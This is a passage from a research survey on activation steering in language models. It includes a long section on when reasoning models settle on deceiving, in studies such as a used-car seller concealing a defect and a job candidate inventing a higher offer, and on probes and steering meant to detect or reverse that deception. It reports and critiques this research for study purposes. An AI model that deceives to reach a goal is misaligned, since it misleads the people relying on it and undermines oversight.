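Bisection also works only if steering can reach the target. In a second game, where the model accepts or rejects a share of 100 tokens, Fan and colleagues moved the acceptance threshold between 30 and 60, but stronger pushes had less and less effect. If the rate rises and then falls as the push gets stronger, two strengths can give the same rate, and bisection may settle on the higher one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which output clearly degenerates, then searching only below it, with a limit on how much prediction may worsen. The adaptive language steering described earlier chooses a new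 strength at every token.

### What counts as a small push

The strength of a push is usually measured relative to the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies each push by the length of the activation it is about to change, so a strength of 0.3 means 30% of that length at every layer and in every model. *Genesis Steering* makes a similar correction between layers, because the typical activation at the layer it finally used was longer than at an earlier layer, by 36% in one model and 14% in another.

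In Pinto's measurements, the chat thresholds differed by a factor of 479 across six response curves from five models. Dividing each threshold by the typical activation length reduced that factor to about 22, or to 2.7 without Gemma-3-12B. So most of the difference between models came from the scale of their activations, but Gemma's relative threshold was still far from the others'.

Researchers can also get the units wrong. Yap reports that the tool-use push at strength 3 was 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream, yet the model called tools in 74% of tasks. If that norm is the root mean square of the individual coordinates, the activation's full length is $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$ times the norm, and the push was about 28% of that length.

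A push can change both the direction and the length of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the two effects. A perpendicular push half as long as the activation turns it by 27° and lengthens it by 12%, while one of equal length turns it by 45° and lengthens it by 41%. Later layers rescale their inputs, so the turn probably matters more than the change in length in most cases. The paper also measures how much activation lengths vary among ordinary tokens, which helps in judging whether a given lengthening is unusual.

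The alternative is to compare the push with differences between real prompts. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its difference-in-means vectors at their original length, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the two sets of prompts.

Averages also hide how much individual prompts vary. As with margins, measuring distance in standard deviations of ordinary activations along the steering direction accounts for this variation. Suppose ordinary activations follow a bell curve along that direction, and every prompt has the same threshold, 10 units from the average prompt. If the standard deviation is 4 units, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations from the average prompt, and about 1 prompt in 160 is already past it. If the standard deviation is 2 units, the threshold is 5 standard deviations away, and fewer than one prompt in a million is past it.

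## When a model settles on honesty or deception

A model that reasons before it answers can cross a behavioural boundary without any steering, because each sentence it writes changes the state it continues from. To locate the crossing, researchers look for the sentence after which honesty or deception becomes much more likely. Merrill and Srivastava did this for deception on a large scale and found no such sentence in many deceptive traces. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) claims more broadly that deceptive states are inherently less stable than honest ones, but most of its evidence has a simpler explanation.

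### Resampling from a fixed prefix

Let $p_k$ be the share of deceptive outcomes among 50 continuations from the first $k$ sentences of a trace, sampled using the method described earlier. Computing $\Delta_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$ for different values of $k$ shows where this share changes sharply.

In one of Merrill and Srivastava's card games, the model wrote "So waiting longer before revealing may be beneficial." The next sentence began "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is", and the deception rate rose sharply.

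*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) had already applied this idea to single tokens, using a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in the outcomes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to sentences in *Thought Anchors*. They took 20 traces, half ending in a wrong answer, from a 14-billion-parameter model working on hard maths problems, and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than calculations did.

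Bogdan and colleagues also deal with a weakness of the plain before-and-after comparison, which understates the effect of predictable sentences. Suppose a sentence leads to deception 90% of the time and its alternatives 10%, but the model would have written that sentence, or an equivalent one, 70% of the time anyway. The rate before the sentence is already $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, so writing it raises the rate by only 0.24. Bogdan and colleagues discard resampled sentences with a similar meaning, which in this example would recover the full difference of 0.8. Merrill and Srivastava's $\Delta_k$ has no such filter, so it may be small for an important but predictable sentence.

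Resampled rates have another useful property, which Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove for forecasts of whether a maths answer will be correct. The current rate already averages over everything the model might write next, so the expected next rate equals the current one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{k+1} \mid \text{first } k \text{ sentences}\,] = p_k$$

If the next sentence is equally likely to take the deception rate to 0.8 or 0.2, the current rate must be 0.5. Rises and falls therefore balance on average across freshly sampled traces. In traces chosen because they ended in deception, rises outweigh falls, since the rate has to reach 1 by the end.

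It follows that large jumps cannot be common. The squared changes along a fresh trace add up, on average, to the variance of the outcome:

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\Delta_k^2] = p_0(1 - p_0)$$

A jump of 0.3 uses up 0.09 of this total. Traces can average at most 2.8 jumps larger than 0.3 when the starting rate $p_0$ is 0.5, and at most about 0.5 such jumps when it is 0.05.

Interrupting the model and making it answer at once takes less compute than resampling, but it measures the model's current preference, whereas resampling measures where its reasoning is likely to end. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points where a small model already had the right answer and inserted a sentence that rejected it in favour of a wrong one. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct 32.2% of the time. When the model was free to continue, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4%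 without the misleading sentence.

### Commitment junctures in five tasks

Merrill and Srivastava tested GPT-OSS-20B and three distilled reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Besides the card game, maze and investment adviser described earlier, they used two tasks with an explicit deceptive option. A used-car seller can disclose or conceal a known defect, and a job candidate can accept an offer, reject it, or reject it while claiming to have a higher one. The prompts contain no instruction to deceive, but each gives the model a goal that deception can help it achieve.

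The rules of each task determine the labels, so the study doesn't have to judge deception by reading replies. Such judgements can be unreliable because deception is hard to tell from confusion. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a dataset of about 200,000 examples in which a further round of labelling changed roughly a quarter of the labels for this reason.

For each situation, the researchers sampled several traces and kept the situation only if the model had been honest in at least one and deceptive in at least one. They then analysed one trace of each kind, collecting 2,500 pairs for each model and task, or 100,000 traces in total. The results therefore concern situations where the model could be either honest or deceptive, and they don't measure how often models deceive.

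Testing every sentence would have taken too much compute, so the researchers searched for the jumps in deception rate. In a deceptive trace, they bisected to find the earliest prefix with a deception rate above one half, then ran eight more rounds of tests in whichever interval had the largest rise. They tested 14 or 15 prefixes in a typical trace, while traces averaged 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model. Even so, the project took about six weeks on 24 graphics processors. Like any bisection, the search can miss other points where the rate crosses one half.

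A deceptive commitment juncture is a rise of more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next, and an honest one is a fall of more than 0.3. The table shows the share of traces with at least one juncture and the average position of the first juncture as a percentage of the trace.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a juncture | Position | Honest traces with a juncture | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
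| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

To check that the junctures make sense to people, the researchers showed each of 100 excerpts from deceptive traces to five crowd workers. When an excerpt stopped just before the juncture, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and found the rest unclear. When it included the juncture sentence, the majority predicted deception in 78.7% of cases.

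In a second check, workers marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. The majority chose the same sentence as the algorithm 96.8% of the time, excluding the roughly one-third of excerpts where workers tied or most saw no clear decision. Individual workers who picked a sentence agreed with the algorithm less often, from 63% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B to 88% for the Llama model. So people can usually recognise a juncture when the text contains a visible decision, but excerpts often don't contain one.

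### Traces with no sharp jump

Between 42% and 84% of deceptive traces, depending on the model, had no deceptive juncture. The share varied even more between tasks. Qwen-7B had a deceptive juncture in 81.8% of its deceptive maze traces, while Qwen-14B had one in only 2.0% of its deceptive job negotiations.

Much of this variation probably comes from how often the model deceives to begin with. If it deceives 90% of the time in some situation, the probability of deception only has to rise from 0.9 to 1 over a deceptive trace, so it cannot jump by 0.3 unless it falls first. Over an honest trace from the same situation, it has to fall from 0.9 to 0. This would explain why the models with the fewest junctures in deceptive traces have the most in honest traces. The pattern is stronger within single tasks. GPT-OSS-20B had junctures in 2.2% of deceptive traces and 78.6% of honest traces as an investment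 adviser, while Qwen-7B had them in 81.8% of deceptive traces and 1.6% of honest traces as a maze guide.

Other traces may change gradually. About two thirds of the rises larger than 0.1 were below 0.2, and three such rises in a row can move a trace from mostly honest to mostly deceptive without a juncture. Sampling error also affects which rises count as junctures, since a true rise of 0.25 would pass the threshold about a third of the time. A model might also settle on honesty or deception only when it writes its answer, after the reasoning has ended.

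Sharp jumps seem more common in maths and logic. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and tracked its confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B's maths traces, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning in that model, but only 13% to 23% of the way through in a Gemma 4 model.

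Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where the model had been wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so every trace contained a large rise. Merrill and Srivastava did not select their deceptive traces this way, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that moral or strategic decisions form more gradually than mathematical ones.

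The definition of commitment can also guarantee that every trace has a commitment point. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) defines this point as the earliest tested prefix after which the model's preferred action never changes again. Such a prefix exists even if the preference strengthened very slowly. The same study found a sentence stating the eventual action, with no later sentence stating a different action, in only 753 of 1,276 decisions.

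There is also no typical moment at which models decide. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the direction they found flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, activations predicted whether a model would act or abstain barely better than the text alone did until three quarters of the way through the reasoning. The AUROC for activations was between 0.64 and 0.68 up to that point and 0.976 at the end, although *Why2Speak* warns that activations at the end may only reflect what the model has just written.

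These findings are compatible if starting rates differ. If a model makes a choice 95% of the time, that choice is easy to predict before the model reasons, and the reasoning will usually contain no juncture.

### Detecting a juncture from inside the model

Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to recognise junctures in four tasks and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used the words performed at about chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54, because the words that signal a decision differ from task to task. For example, "commission" and "risk" signal a commitment to deceive when the model is an investment adviser, while "conceal" does when it is selling a car.

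The final layer's activations did better, at 0.645 to 0.714, and attention patterns were about as good, at 0.641 to 0.729. The most useful attention measures were the balance between attention to the current sentence and attention to earlier text, and how far that balance had shifted from its previous values. Combining attention with compressed activations gave 0.701 to 0.755, with the highest figure for Qwen-7B. When the classifiers were trained on only one task, the best results fell to between 0.654 and 0.714.

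An AUROC of 0.755 shows that junctures in different tasks have something in common, but it is too low for a reliable alarm. If the classifier's scores for junctures and for other sentence boundaries follow bell curves of equal width, catching half the junctures would also flag about 16% of the other boundaries. In Qwen-7B's deceptive traces, roughly one tested boundary in 25 is a juncture, so there would be about eight false alarms for every juncture caught. The classifier's input includes the juncture sentence itself, so it detects a juncture just after it happens rather than predicting it.

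### Patching and steering attention heads

To look for a cause, the researchers compared the original deceptive sentence after each juncture with an honest alternative that the model had written from the same preceding text. They replaced the outputs of selected attention heads during the deceptive sentence with those from the honest one, then measured how much less probable the deceptive sentence became.

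The researchers chose the heads using only the card game. They estimated each head's effect with a gradient calculation and kept the smallest group that at least halved the sentence's average probability per token on validation examples. The groups ranged from 8 heads in the Llama model to 128 in GPT-OSS-20B, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's heads. They then tested the same heads on new card games and on the other tasks.

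The most demanding control replaced the same heads' outputs with averages from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces. If honest information matters, this replacement should have little effect. The table gives the percentage fall in average probability per token.

| Model | Card game: honest source | Card game: deceptive source | Other tasks: honest source | Other tasks: deceptive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
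| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 32.5 | 52.8 | 18.7 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 53.2 | 34.3 | 48.2 | 20.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 45.5 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.4 | 67.1 | 77.3 | 69.1 |

The honest source had a larger effect than the control in every model, but the control's effect was also substantial. In GPT-OSS-20B, the control accounts for nearly 90% of the fall, so most of the effect comes from disrupting the heads rather than adding honest information. Patching randomly chosen heads reduced the probability by 2.5% to 13.6% in the three distilled models and by about 28% in GPT-OSS-20B. Adding a direction that points towards deception should not suppress a deceptive sentence. It mostly didn't in the distilled models, but in GPT-OSS-20B it lowered the sentence's probability by 50.6% on the other tasks.

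The measure is also very sensitive to wording. Halving the probability of each token makes a 15-token sentence about 33,000 times less likely, even if the model would now write a different deceptive sentence instead. The honest replacement also has an advantage over the control because it comes from the same situation. A fairer control would use a differently worded deceptive sentence from the same point in the same trace.

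Steering is a better test because it measures what the model does next. In Qwen-7B, the researchers computed the average difference between honest and deceptive sentences at the selected heads. They added this difference for only the first 50 tokens after each of 50 prefixes. The prefixes all ended just before a juncture and were chosen for their high deception rates. Deception fell in all five tasks, from an average of 63.0% to 51.9%. This is a modest effect in one model, but some other attempts to steer deception have failed. Merrill and Srivastava point out that the model can return to deception once the steering stops, so a longer intervention might achieve more.

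### Flip rates and the more common answer

Yuan and colleagues studied everyday dilemmas instead of games. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chooses between an honest option and a deceptive one, either immediately or after reasoning. The researchers tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, plus Gemini 3 Flash.

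These are recommendations about what someone should do, so they don't show whether the model itself would deceive anyone. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one dilemma, a babysitter has given chicken to a child from a vegetarian family. The options are to tell the parents that the child ate it or to claim that the babysitter did. The second is labelled deceptive, but the model's own reasoning describes the first as partially dishonest too, because it shifts the blame to the child.

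The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and reasoning generally made them more honest. Yuan and colleagues explain this by proposing that deception is metastable, meaning that a model can stay in a deceptive state for a while but small disturbances tend to push it out. They tested this by paraphrasing the dilemma, resampling the reasoning and adding noise to activations. With reasoning, originally deceptive answers flipped more often than originally honest ones in all three tests.

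For resampling, this result would appear even if deceptive states had no special fragility. Suppose a model is honest in 80% of samples for a given dilemma. An honest first answer then has a 20% chance of flipping on the next sample, and a deceptive one has an 80% chance. The same logic applies when dilemmas differ. If two samples come from the same distribution, the order honest–deceptive is exactly as common as deceptive–honest. Writing $H$ for the overall share of honest answers, and $f_H$ and $f_D$ for the flip rates of honest and deceptive answers, we get

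$$H f_H = (1-H) f_D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{f_D}{f_H} = \frac{H}{1-H}$$

With 80% honesty, deceptive answers must flip four times as often as honest ones. Whichever answer is rarer will look fragile.

Paraphrasing and noise can change the overall share, so they could in principle provide real evidence. If $H'$ is the share of honest answers after the disturbance, then

$$H' - H = (1-H) f_D - H f_H$$

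A higher flip rate for deceptive answers isn't enough to show that the disturbance favours honesty. If 80% of answers were honest to begin with, flipping 5% of the honest answers and 20% of the deceptive ones would leave honesty at 80%. If 40% of the deceptive answers flipped instead, honesty would rise to 84%, which would show that the disturbance favours it. The paraphrases also varied the order of the options, and the models were more likely to choose whichever option came last, so some of the flips may be due to order and not to a small change in meaning.

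The researchers added noise with a length of 2% of the last token's vector. When they added it once, before an immediate answer, it had no significant effect except in one model on one of the two datasets. This is unsurprising because in 4,096 dimensions, random noise of that size typically moves a state towards a given boundary by only about 0.03% of the state's length. The asymmetry appeared when they added noise at every step of the reasoning.

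Yuan and colleagues suggest that repeated noise accumulates and helps the model escape deceptive states. But noise during reasoning can also change a token, after which the model continues from different text. The noise then works much like resampling, which produces the same asymmetry without any difference in stability.

Merrill and Srivastava's results also make it unlikely that deception is fragile everywhere. In the investment task, GPT-OSS-20B's honest traces usually contained a sharp fall in the deception rate, and its deceptive traces hardly ever contained a sharp rise. This suggests that deception was the more common outcome in those situations. If so, resampling would make honesty look like the fragile state.

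### Answers during the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning and measured how long it kept the same preference. They used cases where reasoning had changed the answer, with equal numbers ending in honesty and deception. Honest stretches were longer than deceptive ones in Gemma 3 4B, and traces that ended in deception switched between the two more often.

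This is better evidence than the resampling test because the two outcomes are balanced, but the forced answers along the way can still be unbalanced. If each forced answer were an independent draw with an 80% chance of honesty, honest stretches would average 5 sentences and deceptive ones 1.25. In a further comparison, preferences the model eventually abandoned lasted about equally long whether honest or deceptive. Forced answers can also differ greatly from the final answer, as Zhou and colleagues' misleading sentences showed, so a short deceptive stretch may not reflect a real change in where the reasoning is heading.

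The rise in honesty with reasoning is a net change, unlike the flips. But in many of the cases where the answer changed, the instruction to reason was enough to change it before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction must explain those cases.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that the content of the reasoning cannot fully explain the effect, because the text is a poor guide to the decision. They gave Gemma 3 27B's traces to another model, with any stated decision cut off, and asked it to predict the recommendation. It was right for about 97% of the honest traces and 53% of the deceptive ones. They describe the second figure as chance, but a model that was guessing would also have misjudged many of the honest traces. Half the traces were honest, so when the predictor answered "deceptive", it was right about 95% of the time ($0.53/(0.53+0.03)$). The traces therefore contain a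 good deal of information about the decision, although many deceptive ones look as if they will end honestly.

### Paths between deceptive states

The most direct test of the geometry uses interpolation. Yuan and colleagues took pairs of traces that ended in the same kind of recommendation and the same option letter, and recorded the model's state just before the letter in each. They then measured the letter's probability along an arc between the two states. A path "survives" if the probability never drops below 0.5, and a drop below that suggests a hole in the region. The table gives survival rates, first without noise and then with noise scaled to the average length of the two states.

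| Model | Honest pairs, no noise | Deceptive pairs, no noise | Honest pairs, noise | Deceptive pairs, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |

Two of the four models show no difference without noise. With noise, Qwen's counts of surviving paths are 172 and 164 out of 192, a gap within sampling error. Gemma 3 4B shows a clear gap only with stronger noise. When the noise was 1.5 times the states' length, 98.4% of honest paths and 90.8% of deceptive ones survived.

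Gemma 3 12B and Olmo have large gaps, but the paper describes the interpolated states as coming from the last layer, and there such holes are impossible. After the last layer, the model only rescales the state and multiplies it by a matrix. The lead of token $i$ over token $j$ is therefore

$$z_i - z_j = \frac{(w_i - w_j)\cdot h}{r(h)}$$

where $r(h)$ is a positive number that measures the size of the state, and the weights $w$ include any fixed scaling of the coordinates. Every point on the arc has the form $h = a h_1 + b h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two end states and neither $a$ nor $b$ is negative. If token $i$ leads at both ends, it leads everywhere in between.

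Its probability also stays above one half. That condition is equivalent to

$$\sum_{j \ne i} e^{-(z_i - z_j)} < 1$$

The sum is a convex function of the rescaled state, so if it is below 1 at both ends, it is below 1 along the straight line between them. The arc bulges outwards from that line, which makes every lead larger and the sum smaller. Without noise, all paths should therefore survive if both ends start above 0.5.

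The drops must have another cause. Perhaps the interpolated states passed through at least one more layer, in which case real holes are possible, or perhaps some of the end states were already below 0.5. The results for Gemma 3 12B suggest a problem with particular pairs. Of its 192 deceptive paths, 161 survived without noise, and the same number survived with noise equal in norm to the states. If the deceptive region were narrow, that much noise should have pushed more paths out of it.

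Deceptive pairs in Gemma 3 12B were also further apart than honest pairs, with an average cosine of 0.88 (about 28°) compared with 0.94 (about 20°). The deceptive paths were therefore longer and had more chances to leave the region. A more convincing test would match honest and deceptive pairs by angle, check that both ends of each path favour the same answer, and then interpolate at a middle layer, where later layers can create holes in the region.

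## Testing whether a located boundary governs behaviour

A behaviour score can change sign because a push moved the model from one behavioural regime to another. It can also change because the push broke the model's output, because its direction fits only the prompts it came from, or because the scoring missed what the reply went on to say. To separate these cases, researchers compare the push with pushes of equal size in random directions, test it on held-out prompts, reverse it, check that the output is still fluent, and read the full replies.

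### Random directions of equal size

Any large enough push changes a model's output, so a researcher needs to compare it with an equally large push in a random direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for answer correctness on 200 questions and steered along it on 617 others. In Qwen2-7B, the outcome differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest negative and positive pushes. The difference was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the learned direction, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

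Equal length isn't always a fair match, because random pushes mostly fall in directions that the network ignores. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, match the side effects of the pushes instead:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $N$ is a set of neutral sentences, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the steered next-token probabilities $p_T$ are from the unsteered ones $p_0$.

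Researchers steered three models towards saying that they didn't know the answer to a trivia question. On unstable wrong answers, which the model repeated in at most two of five further samples, steering raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. On stable wrong answers, which the model repeated at least four times, steering raised abstentions by only 2 to 5 points. With a stronger push, the random direction also changed unstable answers far more often than stable ones. Answers very close to a boundary can flip under almost any push, so the control has to use the same prompts as the real test.

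A control direction for a neighbouring concept can reveal that the chosen direction may not represent the intended concept, a problem that a random direction would miss. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes steering GPT-OSS-20B along features related to scheming, which made the model show more awareness of being evaluated. Steering along features related to sycophancy had a similar effect, so the first result alone does not show that the chosen features represent scheming.

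### New questions and new wording

With few examples and many dimensions, a difference in means can separate groups that differ only by chance. Suppose a researcher randomly splits $n$ points of pure noise in $d$ dimensions into two halves and computes the difference between their means. Along that direction, the same points show a gap of about $2\sqrt{d/n}$ standard deviations between the halves. With 52 points in 1,536 dimensions, the gap is about 11 standard deviations, so the random halves look perfectly separable. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

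Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied models that abandon correct answers after a user objects. In a pilot with 52 replies to 13 questions, a direction separated giving in from holding firm with an AUROC of 0.81. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when they tested the direction on questions they had not used to compute it. They had to leave out whole questions because replies to the same question share most of their text.

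With more data, the held-out AUROC was 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B. A check with shuffled labels showed that chance alone could produce an AUROC of up to about 0.58. The researchers had decided in advance to run causal tests only if the AUROC reached 0.70, so they did not run them. As a positive control, they used the same method to detect whether the user had objected at all and got an AUROC of 1.00, which showed that the method could find a strong direction where one existed.

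New questions may still share the style of the old ones. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on incorrect answers. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, distinguished the two versions almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions.

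Steering results should also be tested on held-out prompts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares seven ways of choosing a steering direction to improve a model's answers, and none worked consistently on new questions. One method raised the model's reward during training, but on 12 held-out tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

### Reversing the push

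If a direction controls a behaviour, pushing the model's activations one way along it should make the behaviour more common, and pushing them the other way should make it rarer. Zolfaghari's steering experiment failed this check. Without steering, the Llama-3.1-8B version trained on correct answers answered 53% of questions wrongly. A push towards the other version, equal in magnitude to the activation, raised this to 80%, but an equal push in the opposite direction also raised it, to 78%. Both pushes probably disrupted the model, since most of its steered replies that Zolfaghari inspected were repetitive nonsense.

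A reversal can fail even when the direction affects behaviour. If a model refuses 1% of harmless requests, a push away from refusal can lower that rate by at most one percentage point. First-token logits, or prompts that start closer to the boundary, can still show whether the push has an effect.

### Fluency

Scoring programs often label text that is not a meaningful reply. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, one steering setting produced a behaviour score of 0.276 even though 98.3% of the model's outputs were repetition loops.

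The usual remedy is to exclude broken replies, but this can make steering seem to increase a behaviour when it doesn't. Suppose 40 of 100 replies show the target behaviour, and steering leaves those unchanged but turns 50 of the others into nonsense. The rate among readable replies rises from 40% to 80%, even though steering produced no new instances of the behaviour. Researchers should therefore also report successes as a share of all replies. Fluent replies can still come from unnatural internal states, so the comparison with natural activations described earlier is also worth making.

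### Reading the full reply

A model can also recover from steering partway through a reply. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards the unrelated topic of body positions. The model began by discussing standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability, with the steering still on. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered replies. Smaller models did so in under 1%, and the researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered trials. A score based only on the first token would have counted these replies as successfully steered.

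Part of this recovery comes from reading the off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model.

Written reasoning can have a similar effect on refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the reasoning can carry a decision and restore it after the activations are changed. A test on a reasoning model therefore has to cover both the reasoning and the final answer.

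Reading full replies also exposes grading errors. Aamir and Bin Adil give the example "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which a search for the correct answer, "Mars", would mark as correct. Using a model judge that looked for the final answer raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. At first, the program that read the judge's verdicts searched for "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT", so it gave a small model a perfect score on trivia.

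### Directions that separate behaviours without controlling them

A direction can pass every test of separation and still be poor for steering. Consider a state with two numbers:

$$h_1 = y + n, \qquad h_2 = 0.1\,n$$

Suppose a hidden state has two components, $h_1 = y + n$ and $h_2 = n/10$, where $y$ is 1 for honest states and 0 for dishonest ones, and $n$ is noise with a standard deviation of 5. The difference in means is $(1, 0)$, which separates the states poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56, because the noise hides $y$. The best probe is $(1, -10)$, since $h_1 - 10h_2 = y$ exactly. But later layers use only $h_1$, and most of a push along the probe goes into $h_2$, so moving $h_1$ by one unit takes a push about ten units long.

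Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between these two extremes in three models:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

The vector $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of activations within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives the difference in means, and a smaller one corrects more strongly for noise. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference in means, at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well.

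Information that can be read from the activations may also have no causal effect on the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such signals epiphenomenal. A high AUROC is a reason to run a steering test, but it cannot replace one.

### Can steering restore honesty?

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found that a probe trained on lies in one model family could detect lies in two others, with an average AUROC of 0.93. To compare models with different dimensions, Nyoma represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. The result depends partly on prompt length, since transfer to or from one of the three models failed when padding made the honest prompts as long as the deceptive ones.

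Nyoma then tried to steer Qwen2.5-1.5B along the average difference between its lying and honest activations. Adding this direction removed the correct word from the replies for all eight facts, which Nyoma at first counted as success. But the replies were strange, with "Harmony" in place of Mercury and "Snowfall" in place of Everest, and none gave the specific, plausible false answer that a stricter test required. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying restored the truth in none of eight cases. Nyoma concluded that deception can be read from the model's activations but not steered.

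Studies using the MASK benchmark point the other way. MASK first asks a model what it believes in a neutral setting, then pressures it to say something false, and counts it as honest if the two statements agree. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steered seven models at many layers at once, with the strength at layer $\ell$ following a bell curve:

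$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The push is strongest at layer $\mu$ and falls to 61% of that strength $\sigma$ layers away. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score from 20.8 to 38.0. The table shows three other models.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

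Góral and colleagues tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores on all of it. Overfitting can hardly explain Llama's gain, since scores on that quarter would have had to rise by 69 points with no change elsewhere. A more serious weakness is that their "random" control redistributes the steering strength among layers but keeps the honesty directions, so it doesn't test whether the directions matter. Scores did drop in the two Qwen models, so not every disturbance raises them.

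Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found that steering along a single honesty direction significantly raised scores on MASK and reduced deception in the multiplayer game Among Us. When a system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to deflect questions about its own mistakes, steering raised its honesty score to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method. They chose settings that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. One of their methods measures each token's position along an honesty direction and, if the token falls on the dishonest side of a classifier's threshold, reflects it to the other side. If the threshold is 2, a token at −1 moves to 5, one at 1.8 moves to 2.2, and one at 3 doesn't move. The threshold marks where the classifier changes its label, which isn't necessarily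 where the model changes its behaviour.

*Rift*'s negative result is much weaker evidence than these positive ones. With zero successes in eight trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. A method that worked on 17% of questions would fail on all eight more than a fifth of the time. The probe with an AUROC of 0.93 was also different from the steering direction, so the two results don't show that a single direction can be read but not steered. In GPT-2, Nyoma's own steering raised the number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20.

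Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. Nyoma induced lies with a role-playing instruction, so the direction may have captured fiction more than deception, which would explain the odd replies, although a direction from a second game, which involved bluffing, did no better. Herbster and colleagues instead used pairs of prompts that differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or deflect. The choice of layer may also matter, because steering at one layer lowered honesty in two larger Qwen models. So may model size, since the gains Góral and colleagues found grew with size among the Llama models. Finally, inducing a lie requires the model to produce a specific false answer, whereas restoring honesty only requires it to report an answer it already encodes. But this difference cannot explain why subtracting the direction failed. A useful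 next test would apply both kinds of prompt contrast to one model, with several hundred questions.

### How later layers undo a push

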